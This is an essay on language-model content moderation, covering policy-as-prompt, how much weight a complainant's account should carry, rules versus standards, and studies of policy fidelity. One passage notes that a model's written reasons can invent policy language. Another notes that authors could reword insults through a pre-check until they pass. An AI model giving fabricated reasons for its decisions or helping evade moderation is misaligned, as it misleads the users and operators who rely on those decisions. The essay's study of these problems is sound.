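# Should language-model moderators defer to complainants or to written rules?

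## How a language model moderates, and where the complaint comes in

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, hides or removes. The platform writes a policy on what it allows and forbids, and for years human reviewers and fairly simple software applied it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed that division of labour, because an operator can give a model the policy itself and ask whether a post breaks it. An LLM moderator is a model that reads a post and a written policy and labels the post as violating or not.

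Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began testing enforcement tools built on LLMs in early 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, LLMs had taken over about half of the company's human review requests, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese relay of a Financial Times report. Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that some Meta staff complain the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that Meta replied that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people did in its latest tests. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced research towards guidance for the whole industry.

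A moderator that misses the nuance of a post often lacks information that the post does not contain. The person whom the post targets may have that information, but she also has a stake in the outcome and may read the post differently from everyone else. How much weight an LLM moderator should give her word against the text of the policy is easier to discuss with a small case than in general.

### One post, from report to appeal

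In an invented example, a member of a discussion forum writes of another member, "Here comes Grandma, somebody fetch her a map." The target reports the post. She writes that it mocks her memory illness, that it is the twelfth such post, that the posts humiliate her, and that this one should come down. The forum's policy forbids mocking a person's health but has no rule about nicknames, age or running jokes.

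Her report puts the post in a queue. Software then assembles a prompt, the text a language model receives as input, from the policy, the post and an instruction to choose a label. The prompt might also contain the rest of the thread, the eleven earlier posts, or what she wrote in her report. Somebody at the forum has to decide whether to include these, and that decision matters a great deal. The model returns a label, usually with reasons. A human moderator or another piece of software turns the label into an action, such as removing the post, warning its author or doing nothing. The author may then appeal if the post is removed and, where the forum permits it, the target may appeal if it stays up. At Meta, people usually handle the appeals, according to 凤凰网科技.

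A real forum has worked in roughly this way. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, described in an undated post how it ran an LLM moderator on its own discussion site. The prompt told the model to judge every post and give it one of four priorities: urgent, medium, low or ignore. Anything above "ignore" produced a short message in a chat channel, and human moderators decided what to do about it. The first version of the prompt flagged nothing. The developer could not tell whether the site was peaceful or the system broken, so a second version instructed the model to look at posts sceptically and to flag doubtful ones, and the channel filled up. (The developer had also switched to a cheaper model, so the new wording may not account for the whole change.)

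### Policy-as-prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gave this arrangement its name. The platform puts its policy, in ordinary language, directly in the model's prompt, and the model applies it from there. The authors, who work at Spotify, contrast this with the pipeline that large platforms had used until then. In that pipeline, policy staff write guidelines, and human annotators use them to label many example posts. Engineers then train a classifier on the examples, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. When the policy changes, somebody has to produce new labels and retrain the classifier, and going back over the old examples is often impractical.

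Such a classifier learns only from labelled posts, not from the policy itself. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, it must infer the rule from what the forbidden examples have in common. A classifier for mockery of illness would presumably pick up on words like "senile" and "demented". The Grandma post contains neither, so to catch it the forum would need a fair number of labelled posts that allude to an illness without naming it. With policy-as-prompt, the forum could add one sentence to the policy saying, for example, that mockery includes jokes about a symptom, and the model would use it in its next decision.

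OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a useful example because anyone may download and run it. It comes in two sizes, of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The model takes a policy and the content to judge under it, and returns a conclusion along with its reasoning. The developer decides how to use the conclusion, if at all. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. In training, the model labelled content under a policy and earned a reward when its label matched the judgement of human experts. The method therefore still uses labelled examples, but they teach the model how to apply policies in general. The model receives the particular policy only when there is a post to judge.

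That policy can be very short. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California San Diego, shows gpt-oss-safeguard applying a policy that prohibits only requests for credentials or secret keys. The big platforms' policies are much longer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's.

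Having a large model reason through a policy for each post is slow and expensive, so OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and passes only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the reasoning model. A fast classifier looking for insults would probably miss "fetch her a map", and in a layered system the LLM moderator might never receive the post unless a user reported it.

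The prompt can hold past decisions as well as rules. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two, likening rules to civil law, which works from written codes, and past decisions to common law, which works from earlier rulings. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that accept rules and precedents in plain language but return only a choice or a probability, with no written reasons. Precedents generally helped one model but did little for the other's ability to tell violating posts from permitted ones. In the forum case, if the moderators let the eleven earlier posts stand, those posts would be precedents for leaving up the twelfth, even though the target's report uses them as grounds for taking it down.

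An LLM moderator's written reasons seem to be its main advantage, since they could show both the author and the target why it decided as it did, but they should be read with some caution. The model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). If the reasons for keeping the Grandma post mention "friendly teasing between old acquaintances", the model may have invented both the acquaintance and the exception for teasing. Palla and colleagues add that when a decision goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or some interaction of the two. They also ran a small test with GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, in which two versions of a policy that differed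 only in style gave almost the same overall accuracy but different labels for some of the same texts, so a detail like the policy's punctuation could decide whether a borderline post stays up.

### What the post leaves out

A model can follow its policy exactly and still miss what the target is complaining about. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024), an early guide to writing policies for LLMs, includes a sample policy on hate speech. Its protected characteristics include serious disease but not age. However, a person counts as having a protected characteristic only if the text under review identifies her as having it. Under the sample policy, the model must also first check whether the text is non-hateful, and stop there if it is.

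The Grandma post mentions no disease, so as far as the complainant's illness is concerned, the model stops at the first step of that procedure and permits the post. Nothing in her report could change this, because the definition limits the model to the words of the post. Writing the policy this way is sensible because it makes decisions predictable and spares the model from guessing at strangers' medical histories. But the policy will always let through an insult that only its author and target can understand.

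Researchers have mostly tested LLM moderators under the same restriction. Majumdar and colleagues had their models judge 4,000 Bluesky posts one at a time, without the surrounding conversation. They list this as a limitation, since whether a reply is rude may depend on its thread.

### Facts, effect and verdict

The target's account is everything she tells the moderator. It is a few lines long and contains three kinds of statement, and the moderator has different grounds for believing each.

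Some of the complaint is factual. She says that she has a memory illness and that there were eleven earlier posts. The forum can quickly confirm the number of posts from its own records, though it would have to read them to judge whether all eleven were "such" posts. It could confirm her illness only by asking for medical papers, which few forums would want to hold. She also assumes, without saying so, that the author of the post knew about her illness.

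In another part of the complaint, she says that the posts humiliate her. Nobody is better placed to know this, but other people can't verify it. Her humiliation is also compatible with almost any view of the author's intentions, since a person can feel humiliated by a remark that had nothing to do with her.

The rest of her complaint is a verdict that the post "mocks" her illness and should come down. She is applying the policy, or something close to it, and making a decision that belongs to the moderator. The three parts of the complaint are not neatly separated. "It mocks my memory illness" contains both a fact about her health and a verdict about what the post means, so a model that accepts the whole sentence because the fact is plausible also accepts the verdict.

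### Contested harm

People who disagree about the Grandma post may be disagreeing about quite different things.

The complainant and the author may disagree about facts. For example, the author may reply that there were two earlier posts, not eleven, or that nobody on the forum had heard of any illness. Such a dispute has a correct answer, even if the moderator can't find it. The moderator should check the records, ask, or admit that it doesn't know.

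They may agree on the facts but disagree about the meaning. The map could be a joke about forgetting where one is, or about a member who once called herself "Grandma" and keeps posting in the wrong section of the forum. Majumdar and colleagues found similar disagreements between two LLMs, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, applying the same policy. Gemma often labelled posts "rude" that Qwen labelled safe; Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers separately reviewed the disagreements and picked the better decision in each: Gemma's, Qwen's, both or neither. In the rude-or-safe cases, they made the same choice only 40% of the time.

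A third kind of dispute is about the post's effect. Everyone may accept that the post was a dig at her memory and that it upset her, yet some will call this offence, an unpleasant moment of a kind that happens daily on any forum. Others will call it harm, because a twelfth joke about an illness can drive a person out of a community she relies on. Repetition matters here in a way that it doesn't when the dispute is about what a single post means.

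Finally, people may agree that a post does harm but disagree about removing it. For *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed twelve people who find ordinary content distressing because of phobias, trauma or events in their lives. One, who had recently had a miscarriage, was devastated by a friend's pregnancy announcement. The facts and meaning of that post are plain, and few would dismiss her grief as mere offence. Yet she did not blame her friend, and it is hard to imagine a policy that would remove the announcement. The researchers' answer was a browser extension that alters or obscures upsetting material for one reader and leaves the post unchanged for everyone else. On the forum, the milder options would be a warning to the author or a setting that hides his posts from her.

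A contested harm is an alleged harm where informed people disagree about what the post means, whether its effect counts as harm, or whether that harm justifies removal. Disputes about facts fall outside the definition because the people in them are, by assumption, not yet informed. This distinction matters in practice because a missing fact can settle what looked like a deep disagreement about meaning. For example, it is very hard to read the map joke as innocent if its author wrote last week that the target "won't remember this thread tomorrow".

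### Counting errors

An LLM moderator can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a permitted post that it labels as violating, and a false negative is a violating post that it labels as permitted. Recall is the share of violating posts that it catches. If the forum has 50 violating posts in a month and the model labels 40 of them as violating, its recall is 80% and the other ten are false negatives. Recall means little by itself because it doesn't account for false positives. A moderator that removed every post on the forum would have a recall of 100%. By contrast, Majumdar and colleagues found that, in a random sample of posts, Bluesky's existing moderation service made no false positives but caught only 12% of the posts that human annotators considered unsafe.

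These definitions work only if somebody already knows which posts violate the policy. In the Bluesky study, two of the authors labelled every post and a third resolved their disagreements. This is reasonable for most posts, but when a harm is contested, the labellers are deciding the very question in dispute. Annotators who saw only the eight words about Grandma and the map would most likely mark the post as permitted, and a model that left it up would be counted as correct. If they had also read the target's report and the eleven earlier posts, they might mark it as violating, and leaving it up would count as a false negative.

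### Four roles for a complaint

A forum that wants to take complaints seriously still has to decide what a complaint is for. A complaint might have one of four roles, and each leads to a different result for the Grandma post.

The most modest role for a complaint is to trigger review. The target's report only brings the post before the moderator. The model receives the policy and the post, finds no mention of anyone's health, and very probably permits the post. This limits the harm from a malicious report to one wasted review, but it also means that a truthful report achieves nothing beyond a review if the decisive information is in the complaint. Developers may well adopt this arrangement without deliberately choosing it, because a model like gpt-oss-safeguard has one input for the policy and one for the content, but no separate input for the complaint.

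A complaint can also be evidence. The forum puts her account in the prompt, preferably along with the earlier posts, and the model weighs it with everything else. If the earlier posts are about forgotten names and lost keys, they support her reading and the post comes down. If they are about threads in the wrong section, her account is much weaker evidence, although her distress may be real. The prompt that Discourse used has something like this in its instruction to consider "community signals", including likes, flags and replies. Another instruction is to recognise when flags should trigger action, so a single report may both trigger action and serve as evidence. The prompt also describes the guidelines as an aid to human judgement, "not as rigid rules", but doesn't specify how much a flag should count. When a prompt leaves that open, the model will still give the complaint some weight,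 but no one at the forum will have chosen how much.

The policy can instead make a complaint a condition of violation, which is called a self-report requirement. The forum would then forbid mocking a member's health *if that member reports it*. If only a friend reports the Grandma post on the target's behalf, it stays up, however cruel it is. If the target reports it herself, the moderator must still decide whether the post is mockery and whether it concerns her health.

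In the strongest role, the complaint settles the matter. If the target calls the post mockery of her illness, the moderator treats it as mockery under the policy. The moderator is then deferring to her, replacing its own judgement with hers, whereas a moderator that treated her account as evidence might still disagree. The model would have little to do beyond confirming that the post refers to her and that her complaint is about health. It would no longer miss veiled insults for lack of background knowledge, at least when their targets report them. But it would also remove the post if the joke really was about threads in the wrong section, and the author would have no argument on appeal, because all that counted was whether she had complained.

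A forum can treat the parts of her account differently. It could check the number of earlier posts itself, treat her illness as probable, and let the moderator decide whether a joke about a map is a joke about her memory. It would then defer to her only on how the earlier posts affected her.

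## The choice between precise rules and open standards

How much the target's account can help her depends partly on how the forum words its policy. Suppose the forum is choosing between two versions of its health clause. One reads, "Do not mock another member's health." The other reads, "Do not name another member's medical condition, and do not call another member senile, demented or any other word on the attached list."

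Lawyers would call the version with the list a rule and the version about mockery a standard. A rule specifies in advance when it applies, while a standard leaves that to somebody's judgement in each case. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, and "don't drive too fast" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. A forum that adopts the list has therefore already decided about "senile", while one that adopts the standard won't decide about jokes about maps until somebody makes one.

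*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes a law's level of detail, or how finely it separates kinds of behaviour, from when it draws those distinctions. A rule can be crude, like a ban on ten words, or elaborate, like much of Meta's 26,298-word policy. People who complain that rules are blunt are often objecting only to short ones.

### Where a rule misfires

Every rule has a purpose. The forum lists "senile" because people who use the word about another member are usually mocking her. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described rules as entrenched generalisations, meaning that a rule binds even when following it does not serve its purpose. A moderator who drops the rule whenever it fails to serve its purpose is applying the purpose itself, which is a standard.

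The list removes some harmless posts (it is over-inclusive) and misses some mockery (it is under-inclusive). If a member writes, "She's told us all she has dementia, so be patient with her," the rule requires the post's removal because it names a medical condition, although nobody would call it mockery. The Grandma post stays up because it names no condition and uses no listed word. Redrafting tends to replace one error with another. If the forum adds "map" to the list, the rule also removes the hiking thread. If it adds an exception for supportive posts, a moderator has to judge what is supportive, which brings back part of the standard.

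Rules also go out of date. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects that laws written for particular new technologies are "bespoke but brittle". A forum can amend its policy faster than a legislature can amend a law, but people who want to insult each other adapt quickly too. Once "senile" is on a list of banned words, they have every reason to imply the same thing in words that aren't on it.

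As written, the standard covers the Grandma post and spares the plea for patience, because it restates the purpose. Errors arise when a moderator applies it. A moderator that doesn't know about the illness will miss the mockery in the map joke, and one that takes offence easily will see mockery in harmless posts.

### What each costs

Kaplow's main argument is that rules usually cost more to write than standards, because somebody has to work out the answers beforehand, but usually cost less to use, both for the people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator. Writing a rule is therefore more worthwhile when there are more cases.

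Suppose a rule costs a forum 1,000 units to write and 0.05 units each time a moderator applies it, while a standard costs 100 units to write and 1.00 unit per case. After *n* cases, the rule has cost 1,000 + 0.05*n* and the standard 100 + 1.00*n*. The totals are equal when 900 = 0.95*n*, at about 947 cases, after which the rule is cheaper. A forum with 200 reports a month would reach that point in under five months.

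If an LLM moderator applies the standard at 0.06 units per case, the difference per case falls from 0.95 to 0.01, and the break-even point moves to 90,000 cases. The same forum would take 37 and a half years to reach that number, so the rule is hardly worth writing for a small forum. Facebook's users, however, were already flagging more than a million items a day in the 2010s, and at that rate 90,000 cases arrive in little more than two hours. On these figures, the model makes the standard affordable for a giant platform, but the rule is still cheaper.

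That last result depends on a difference of 0.01 units per case. An LLM moderator's cost per decision comes largely from the text it reads, and a detailed rulebook is longer than a standard. If reading the rulebook raises the rule's cost to 0.06 units per case, the standard is cheaper at every volume.

Mistakes can matter far more than any of this. Suppose that each wrong decision costs the forum and its members 5 units, in appeals, lost posts and people who leave. The full cost per case is then the cost of applying the norm plus 5 times the share of decisions that are wrong, and the break-even point is

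A rule and a standard have the same total cost after *n* cases, where *n* = (writing cost of rule − writing cost of standard) ÷ (full cost per case of standard − full cost per case of rule).

If the number below the line is zero or negative, the rule never becomes cheaper.

| Who applies the standard | Wrong under the rule | Wrong under the standard | Cost per case, rule | Cost per case, standard | Rule is cheaper after |
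|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | not counted | not counted | 0.05 | 1.00 | about 947 cases |
| LLM moderator | not counted | not counted | 0.05 | 0.06 | 90,000 cases |
| LLM moderator | 4% | 3% | 0.25 | 0.21 | never |
| LLM moderator | 4% | 6% | 0.25 | 0.36 | about 8,200 cases |

Here, one percentage point of error is worth 0.05 units per case, five times the difference in cost between applying a rule and applying a standard. When judgement costs this little, the choice between them depends mostly on which produces fewer or less serious mistakes.

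The figures in the error columns depend, though, on what counts as an error. A test that scores a model only against a rule's wording does not count the mistakes caused by the rule itself, such as leaving the Grandma post up, so it makes the rule look better than it is.

The table also omits the burden on people who write posts, which Kaplow does count. They can quickly check a list of words, but under the standard they must guess what a moderator would think. When people can easily look up a rule, Kaplow expects them to follow it more closely than they would follow a standard.

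### Why the large platforms wrote rulebooks

The large platforms began with something close to standards. Facebook's early internal guidance was about a page long and listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people. Charlotte Willner, one of the company's early moderators, recalled being trained mostly to remove whatever made her feel bad. In mid-2006, YouTube's reviewers also worked from a single page, which the company replaced within months with a six-page booklet.

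Dave Willner, who later co-wrote a guide to LLM policies, took on the drafting of Facebook's moderation rules in 2009. His first version had roughly 15,000 words. He wanted every reviewer to reach the same decision on a post, but forty college students would not agree on what a word like "racist" covered. So he replaced terms that called for a value judgement with observable features. His example was that a company can tell moderators to delete photos of orange hats, but not photos of ugly clothes. His colleague Jud Hoffman and his team took the same approach to threats, removing any post that specified at least three of time, place, method and target.

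Volume was one reason platforms moved from open standards to precise rules. Users were uploading 20 hours of video to YouTube every minute in May 2009 and 48 hours two years later, which left less time for delicate judgements. Another reason was that the users and moderators changed. Facebook's first moderators were mostly young Californians much like its first users, and a vague instruction to take down mean posts worked tolerably well while everyone had similar ideas of what was mean. Then the users became far more diverse, and Facebook opened an office in Dublin, set up a team in Hyderabad and began to outsource its reviews. The new moderators could follow the same rules more easily than they could agree on what was mean.

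### Does cheap judgement make the rulebook unnecessary?

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) predicted that technology would make the choice between rules and standards pointless. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands for every possible situation. Citizens would receive the command for their situation, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. It would be as clear as a rule and fit the situation as closely as a standard.

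Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes the more modest argument that cheap computation favours standards. Montana once replaced its speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of what they had to do. An app could give them that notice by predicting what speed would be legally reasonable given the road, the weather and the hour.

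The forum could offer something similar by letting members submit a draft to the LLM moderator before posting it. The author of the Grandma post would then have some idea whether it would be allowed. But the model would judge the draft without the target's account, and might well reverse its decision once she complained and explained the joke. An advance check therefore helps least with posts whose meaning only the target can explain. A malicious author could also use the check to reword an insult until it passed.

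An LLM moderator relieves most of the volume pressure that led platforms to write rulebooks. It also replaces thousands of reviewers with one decision-maker, though only while the forum keeps the same model and prompt. Gemma and Qwen often gave different verdicts on what was rude when applying the same policy to the same posts. But a model can't make users agree with each other. "Grandma" is a respectful way to address an older woman in some places and a jibe in others. The model will return a verdict either way, but users who disagree with it have no more reason to accept it than they had to accept a contract reviewer's.

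In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) replied directly to the prediction about micro-directives. They concede that general rules are over- and under-inclusive, and call this a form of arbitrariness, since lawmakers could just as well have drawn the line elsewhere. But they worry about responsibility. An official who applies a general rule can cite it as a reason, which distinguishes the decision from mere say-so. A state that passes on commands a machine has derived from patterns in data is much less able to do this, and its citizens can't understand those commands as the state's decisions. Endicott and Yeung are writing about governments and commands personalised from behavioural data, so their argument applies less directly to a forum with a written standard. Still, if the policy requires only decency and the model's output determines what counts as decent, the forum's owners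 have decided very little, and an aggrieved member will have trouble finding a person to dispute the decision with.

### The argument for following the text

Fidelity to the text means that the moderator follows the written policy and gives the complainant's account only the weight that the policy allows. The argument for it is that users can know the rules in advance, similar cases are treated alike, the moderator's power is limited, and the people who write the policy can be held accountable for it.

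Speakers should be able to find out in advance what will get a post removed. If the Grandma post comes down because of an illness its author had never heard of, he had no way of knowing that it was prohibited. States must meet a similar requirement, known as legality, under international human-rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits restrictions on expression only if they are "provided by law". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, takes this to mean that a restriction must be public, be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct, and not give its enforcers unfettered discretion. An open term can meet that test if published examples or past decisions give it a reasonably settled meaning.

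The treaty binds states rather than companies, but Meta has made commitments under the UN's principles on business and human rights. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) concerned two posts, one about a transgender woman in a university's women's bathroom and one about a transgender girl who had won a race. When the posts went up, exceptions in Meta's internal guidance allowed calls to exclude people from sports by gender and, in cases escalated to specialist teams, from bathrooms. Users could not read these exceptions until Meta published them in January 2025, so however precise the exceptions were, they gave users no notice of what was allowed. The Board was troubled by other parts of the January revision but found that publishing the exceptions made the rules more transparent and accessible.

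Notice also helps people who want to misbehave. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that when a state leaves a rule unenforced, people get a fairly clear signal of how far they can go. An unenforced standard sends a noisier signal, and some people may comply because they are unsure. An author who sees "demented" stay up for a week knows that nobody is enforcing the forum's list. If a joke about a map stays up, he can't tell whether the moderators missed it or thought it harmless. But the same uncertainty will silence people who meant no harm. Notice matters most where the penalty is heavy, because an author who loses his account without warning is harmed much more than one who loses a single post and receives an explanation.

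Fidelity is also supposed to secure equal treatment: like posts should get like decisions, whoever complains and however well she writes. For *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who had considerable discretion. Faced with similar cases, a magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed with each other only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. Yet the researchers could approximate most of the magistrates with a short series of questions about such things as age and earlier warrants. The magistrates had not really escaped rules; each seems to have had a private set. (The researchers matched cases using court data, which omit some of what the magistrates heard, so some of the disagreement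 may have been justified.)

A single LLM moderator avoids disagreement between magistrates, but it may have private rules. The direction of its errors may also depend on the model. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in criminal cases, commercial models that erred leaned towards the statute's default outcome, while open-weight models that erred leaned towards unsupported grounds.

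The premise about equal treatment doesn't settle which posts are alike. The forum might receive the sentence about Grandma and the map twice, once about a woman with a memory illness and once about a member who chose the nickname herself and always gets lost in the menus. A moderator that gives both posts the same label treats the two women quite differently, even though it treats the words equally. Equal treatment is a good reason to ask the same questions about every post, but the moderator can still assign different labels when the answers differ.

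Written rules are also meant to restrain the moderator. Bernstein (2025) complains in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* that the US Supreme Court's standards give judges considerable discretion and often lead to inconsistent and unworkable results in the lower courts. An LLM moderator that may remove whatever it considers mockery has similar discretion, and on a big platform it would use it far more often than any judge.

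But even detailed rules leave discretion to the people applying them. Meta's bullying policy protects minors from claims about their gender identity unless they are "voluntary" public figures. An athlete becomes a public figure by appearing in a specified number of news articles, but deciding whether she is a voluntary one requires a judgement about whether she has engaged with her fame. Meta thought that the runner had done so "to some extent", because she had spoken to a school newspaper about her transition. A majority of the Oversight Board agreed with the result for different reasons, including that she had chosen to compete in a state championship before large crowds. The minority did not accept that a child becomes a voluntary public figure by entering a race.

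Following the written rules also makes accountability clearer. When a moderator keeps to the text, whoever wrote it is responsible for a bad outcome, and users know to ask for a better clause. When a moderator improvises, it is harder to tell whether the policy or its application was at fault. This is a strong argument for keeping to the text, but it depends on the people who live under a policy having some influence over it, and they may have none. The Oversight Board described Meta's changes of January 2025 as hastily announced, and was concerned that the company had not publicly shared what human-rights review, if any, it had carried out beforehand. The Board recommended that Meta identify how the changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people and report on its progress every six months. A moderator that follows a policy faithfully also reproduces whatever its writers overlooked, and a complaint may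 be the only way for someone they never consulted to point that out.

This is the most serious objection to fidelity, but it supports changing the policy more clearly than overriding it. Nobody chose the complainant to speak for other people with memory illnesses, some of whom may prefer robust teasing to special protection. The forum probably didn't consult the author of the post. The forum could record cases in which a credible account conflicts with the policy's text, and have its staff revisit the clause when such cases accumulate.

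### What the wording lets in

Almost nothing in the target's account can affect the decision under the list. She could point to a listed word that the moderator had overlooked, but the rule has no condition that covers her illness, the eleven earlier posts or her humiliation. An LLM moderator that removed the Grandma post on those grounds would depart from the policy, even if its written reasons presented the removal as kind.

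Under the standard, her illness and the earlier posts become relevant because they help determine whether the joke mocks her health. Her humiliation matters less, because the clause forbids mocking people rather than upsetting them. It would matter more if the forum had written "Do not degrade another member".

A standard can let the model consider the complainant's account, but it doesn't determine how much of that account to believe. Harassment law narrows this gap by adding an outside test to the complainant's perception. If the forum's standard tells the model to judge only the words of the post, as the sample hate-speech policy did, it excludes her account as firmly as the list would.

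A written rule can take complaints into account. Hoffman recalled that Facebook's reviewers seldom knew the history between two people, so they generally removed a post as bullying if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they didn't like it. The rule was quick to apply, but it depended almost entirely on the complainant, and Hoffman was certain that people gamed it.

The forum could write a narrower rule to remove a post if the target has told the moderators about a health condition, the post alludes to a symptom of it, and the same person has made at least two such posts about her before. Moderators would still have to judge whether a map alludes to memory loss, but that is a smaller judgement than whether a post is mockery. The poster could read in the policy that repetition counts against him, and the target would know which facts to supply. The rule wouldn't cover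 a single vicious joke from a stranger, so the forum would still need the standard for that case.

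## How closely models follow a written policy

The choice between the list and the standard matters little if the LLM moderator doesn't apply what the forum wrote. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by having a model label posts that people have already labelled and counting how often the labels match. This measures agreement with people rather than policy fidelity, which is how closely a moderator's decisions match what the written policy requires. A model can agree with people most of the time while making little use of the policy, because most policies forbid roughly what most people find nasty.

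When a policy departs from common opinion, a model can agree with human annotators and still fail to follow the policy. The forum's list, for example, requires the removal of "She's told us all she has dementia, so be patient with her." Annotators asked whether the post is abusive will say no, and a model that relies on its general sense of abuse will agree with them and leave the post up, against the policy.

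In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) reviewed the early studies and found that most focused on accuracy, the share of decisions that match the reference labels. In one, ChatGPT usually labelled texts more accurately than paid crowd workers. Another reported about 95% accuracy on images. The models in those studies are obsolete, but researchers still often report a single agreement figure.

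### One post under different instructions

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested fidelity more directly by writing three short policies and having models apply them one at a time. Under the wording policy, a text is unsafe if its sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, but a mild or passing one is allowed. Under the intent policy, it is unsafe if the author personally expresses, endorses or encourages "real-world sensitive behaviours". Under the instructions policy, it is unsafe only if it contains practical guidance for such behaviour, so merely asking for guidance is allowed.

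The models tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. The texts came from four existing datasets: 20,000 online comments (Civil Comments), posts from X about subjects such as drugs and self-harm (X-Sensitive), a moderation dataset from OpenAI, and 5,000 conversations between people and a chatbot (ToxicChat).

The datasets' original labels group every kind of harm into one "unsafe" class. Judged by those labels, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both caught at least 92% of the unsafe texts in every dataset. The models' results varied much more across the separate policies. On Civil Comments, accuracy and recall were as follows.

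| Model | Wording: accuracy / recall | Intent: accuracy / recall | Instructions: accuracy / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.33 | 0.98 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.50 |

Under the wording policy, the models were too strict. At least one of them flagged "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day", although the policy allows mild expressions that aren't aimed at anyone. Under the intent policy, they were too lenient and missed many implicitly hostile comments.

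Zhang and colleagues also picked out texts that violate one policy and comply with another, and counted how often a model got both labels right. For example, asking a chatbot "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" violates the intent policy but not the instructions policy, because the question contains no instructions. Llama labelled it unsafe under both. On ToxicChat texts where these two policies called for different labels, the models got both right between 6% and 17% of the time. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The models do worse than chance because they tend to give a text the same label whichever policy is in the prompt.

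The list and the standard call for opposite labels on the plea for patience and, if the target is right about the joke, on the Grandma post too. If the model gives each post the same label under both versions, the forum's choice of wording makes no difference.

The choice of model can make a large difference. Given the same X-Sensitive posts and the same prompt under the instructions policy, Gemini and GPT-5.2 each caught 20% of the violating posts, while Llama and Qwen each caught 99%. But Llama and Qwen mislabelled about a fifth of all the posts, nearly always by flagging permitted ones.

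### What accuracy hides

Gemini had an accuracy of 0.92 and a recall of 0.25 for intent on Civil Comments. It could miss three quarters of the violating comments and still classify 92% of all comments correctly because violations were rare. The missed violations were at most 8% of all comments, so at most about 11% of comments violated the policy.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments violate the policy. Gemini catches 25 of them and misses 75. Its 92% accuracy means 80 errors in total, so it also flags five permitted comments. Its accuracy is barely better than the 90% of a program that permits everything and catches no violations. Llama's accuracy is lower than the program's, at 89%, but it catches 62 of the 100 violations, while also flagging 72 permitted comments.

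Posts that users report break the rules far more often than the comments do. Suppose half of the reported posts violate the policy and each model keeps the error rates it had on the comments.

| Moderator | Caught / wrongly flagged, 100 of 1,000 violate | Accuracy | Caught / wrongly flagged, 500 of 1,000 violate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 / 5 | 92% | 125 / 3 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 / 72 | 89% | 310 / 40 | 77% |
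| Permits everything | 0 / 0 | 90% | 0 / 0 | 50% |

The ranking of the two models reverses, although neither has changed. Real error rates would probably shift too, since reported posts are often harder to judge. A forum that wants an LLM moderator to handle complaints should therefore test it on posts that people complained about, and measure missed insults and wrongful removals separately. The forum has to decide for itself how many missed insults are worth one wrongly removed post, because no accuracy figure can determine that.

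### Who wrote the answer key

All of these results depend on the reference labels, and people wrote very few of them. Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, score each text from 0 to 10 on six features without showing it the policies. Three of the features were how much the text dealt with a harmful theme, how much its author supported what it described, and how much the author kept a distance from it. Simple formulas then turned the scores into labels. A text violated the intent policy if it scored above 3 for both theme and support, and its support score exceeded its distance score by more than 2. One commenter asked why Canada would want more immigrants from Somalia. GPT-4.1 gave the comment 8 for theme, 4 for support and 0 for distance, so the formula labelled it unsafe.

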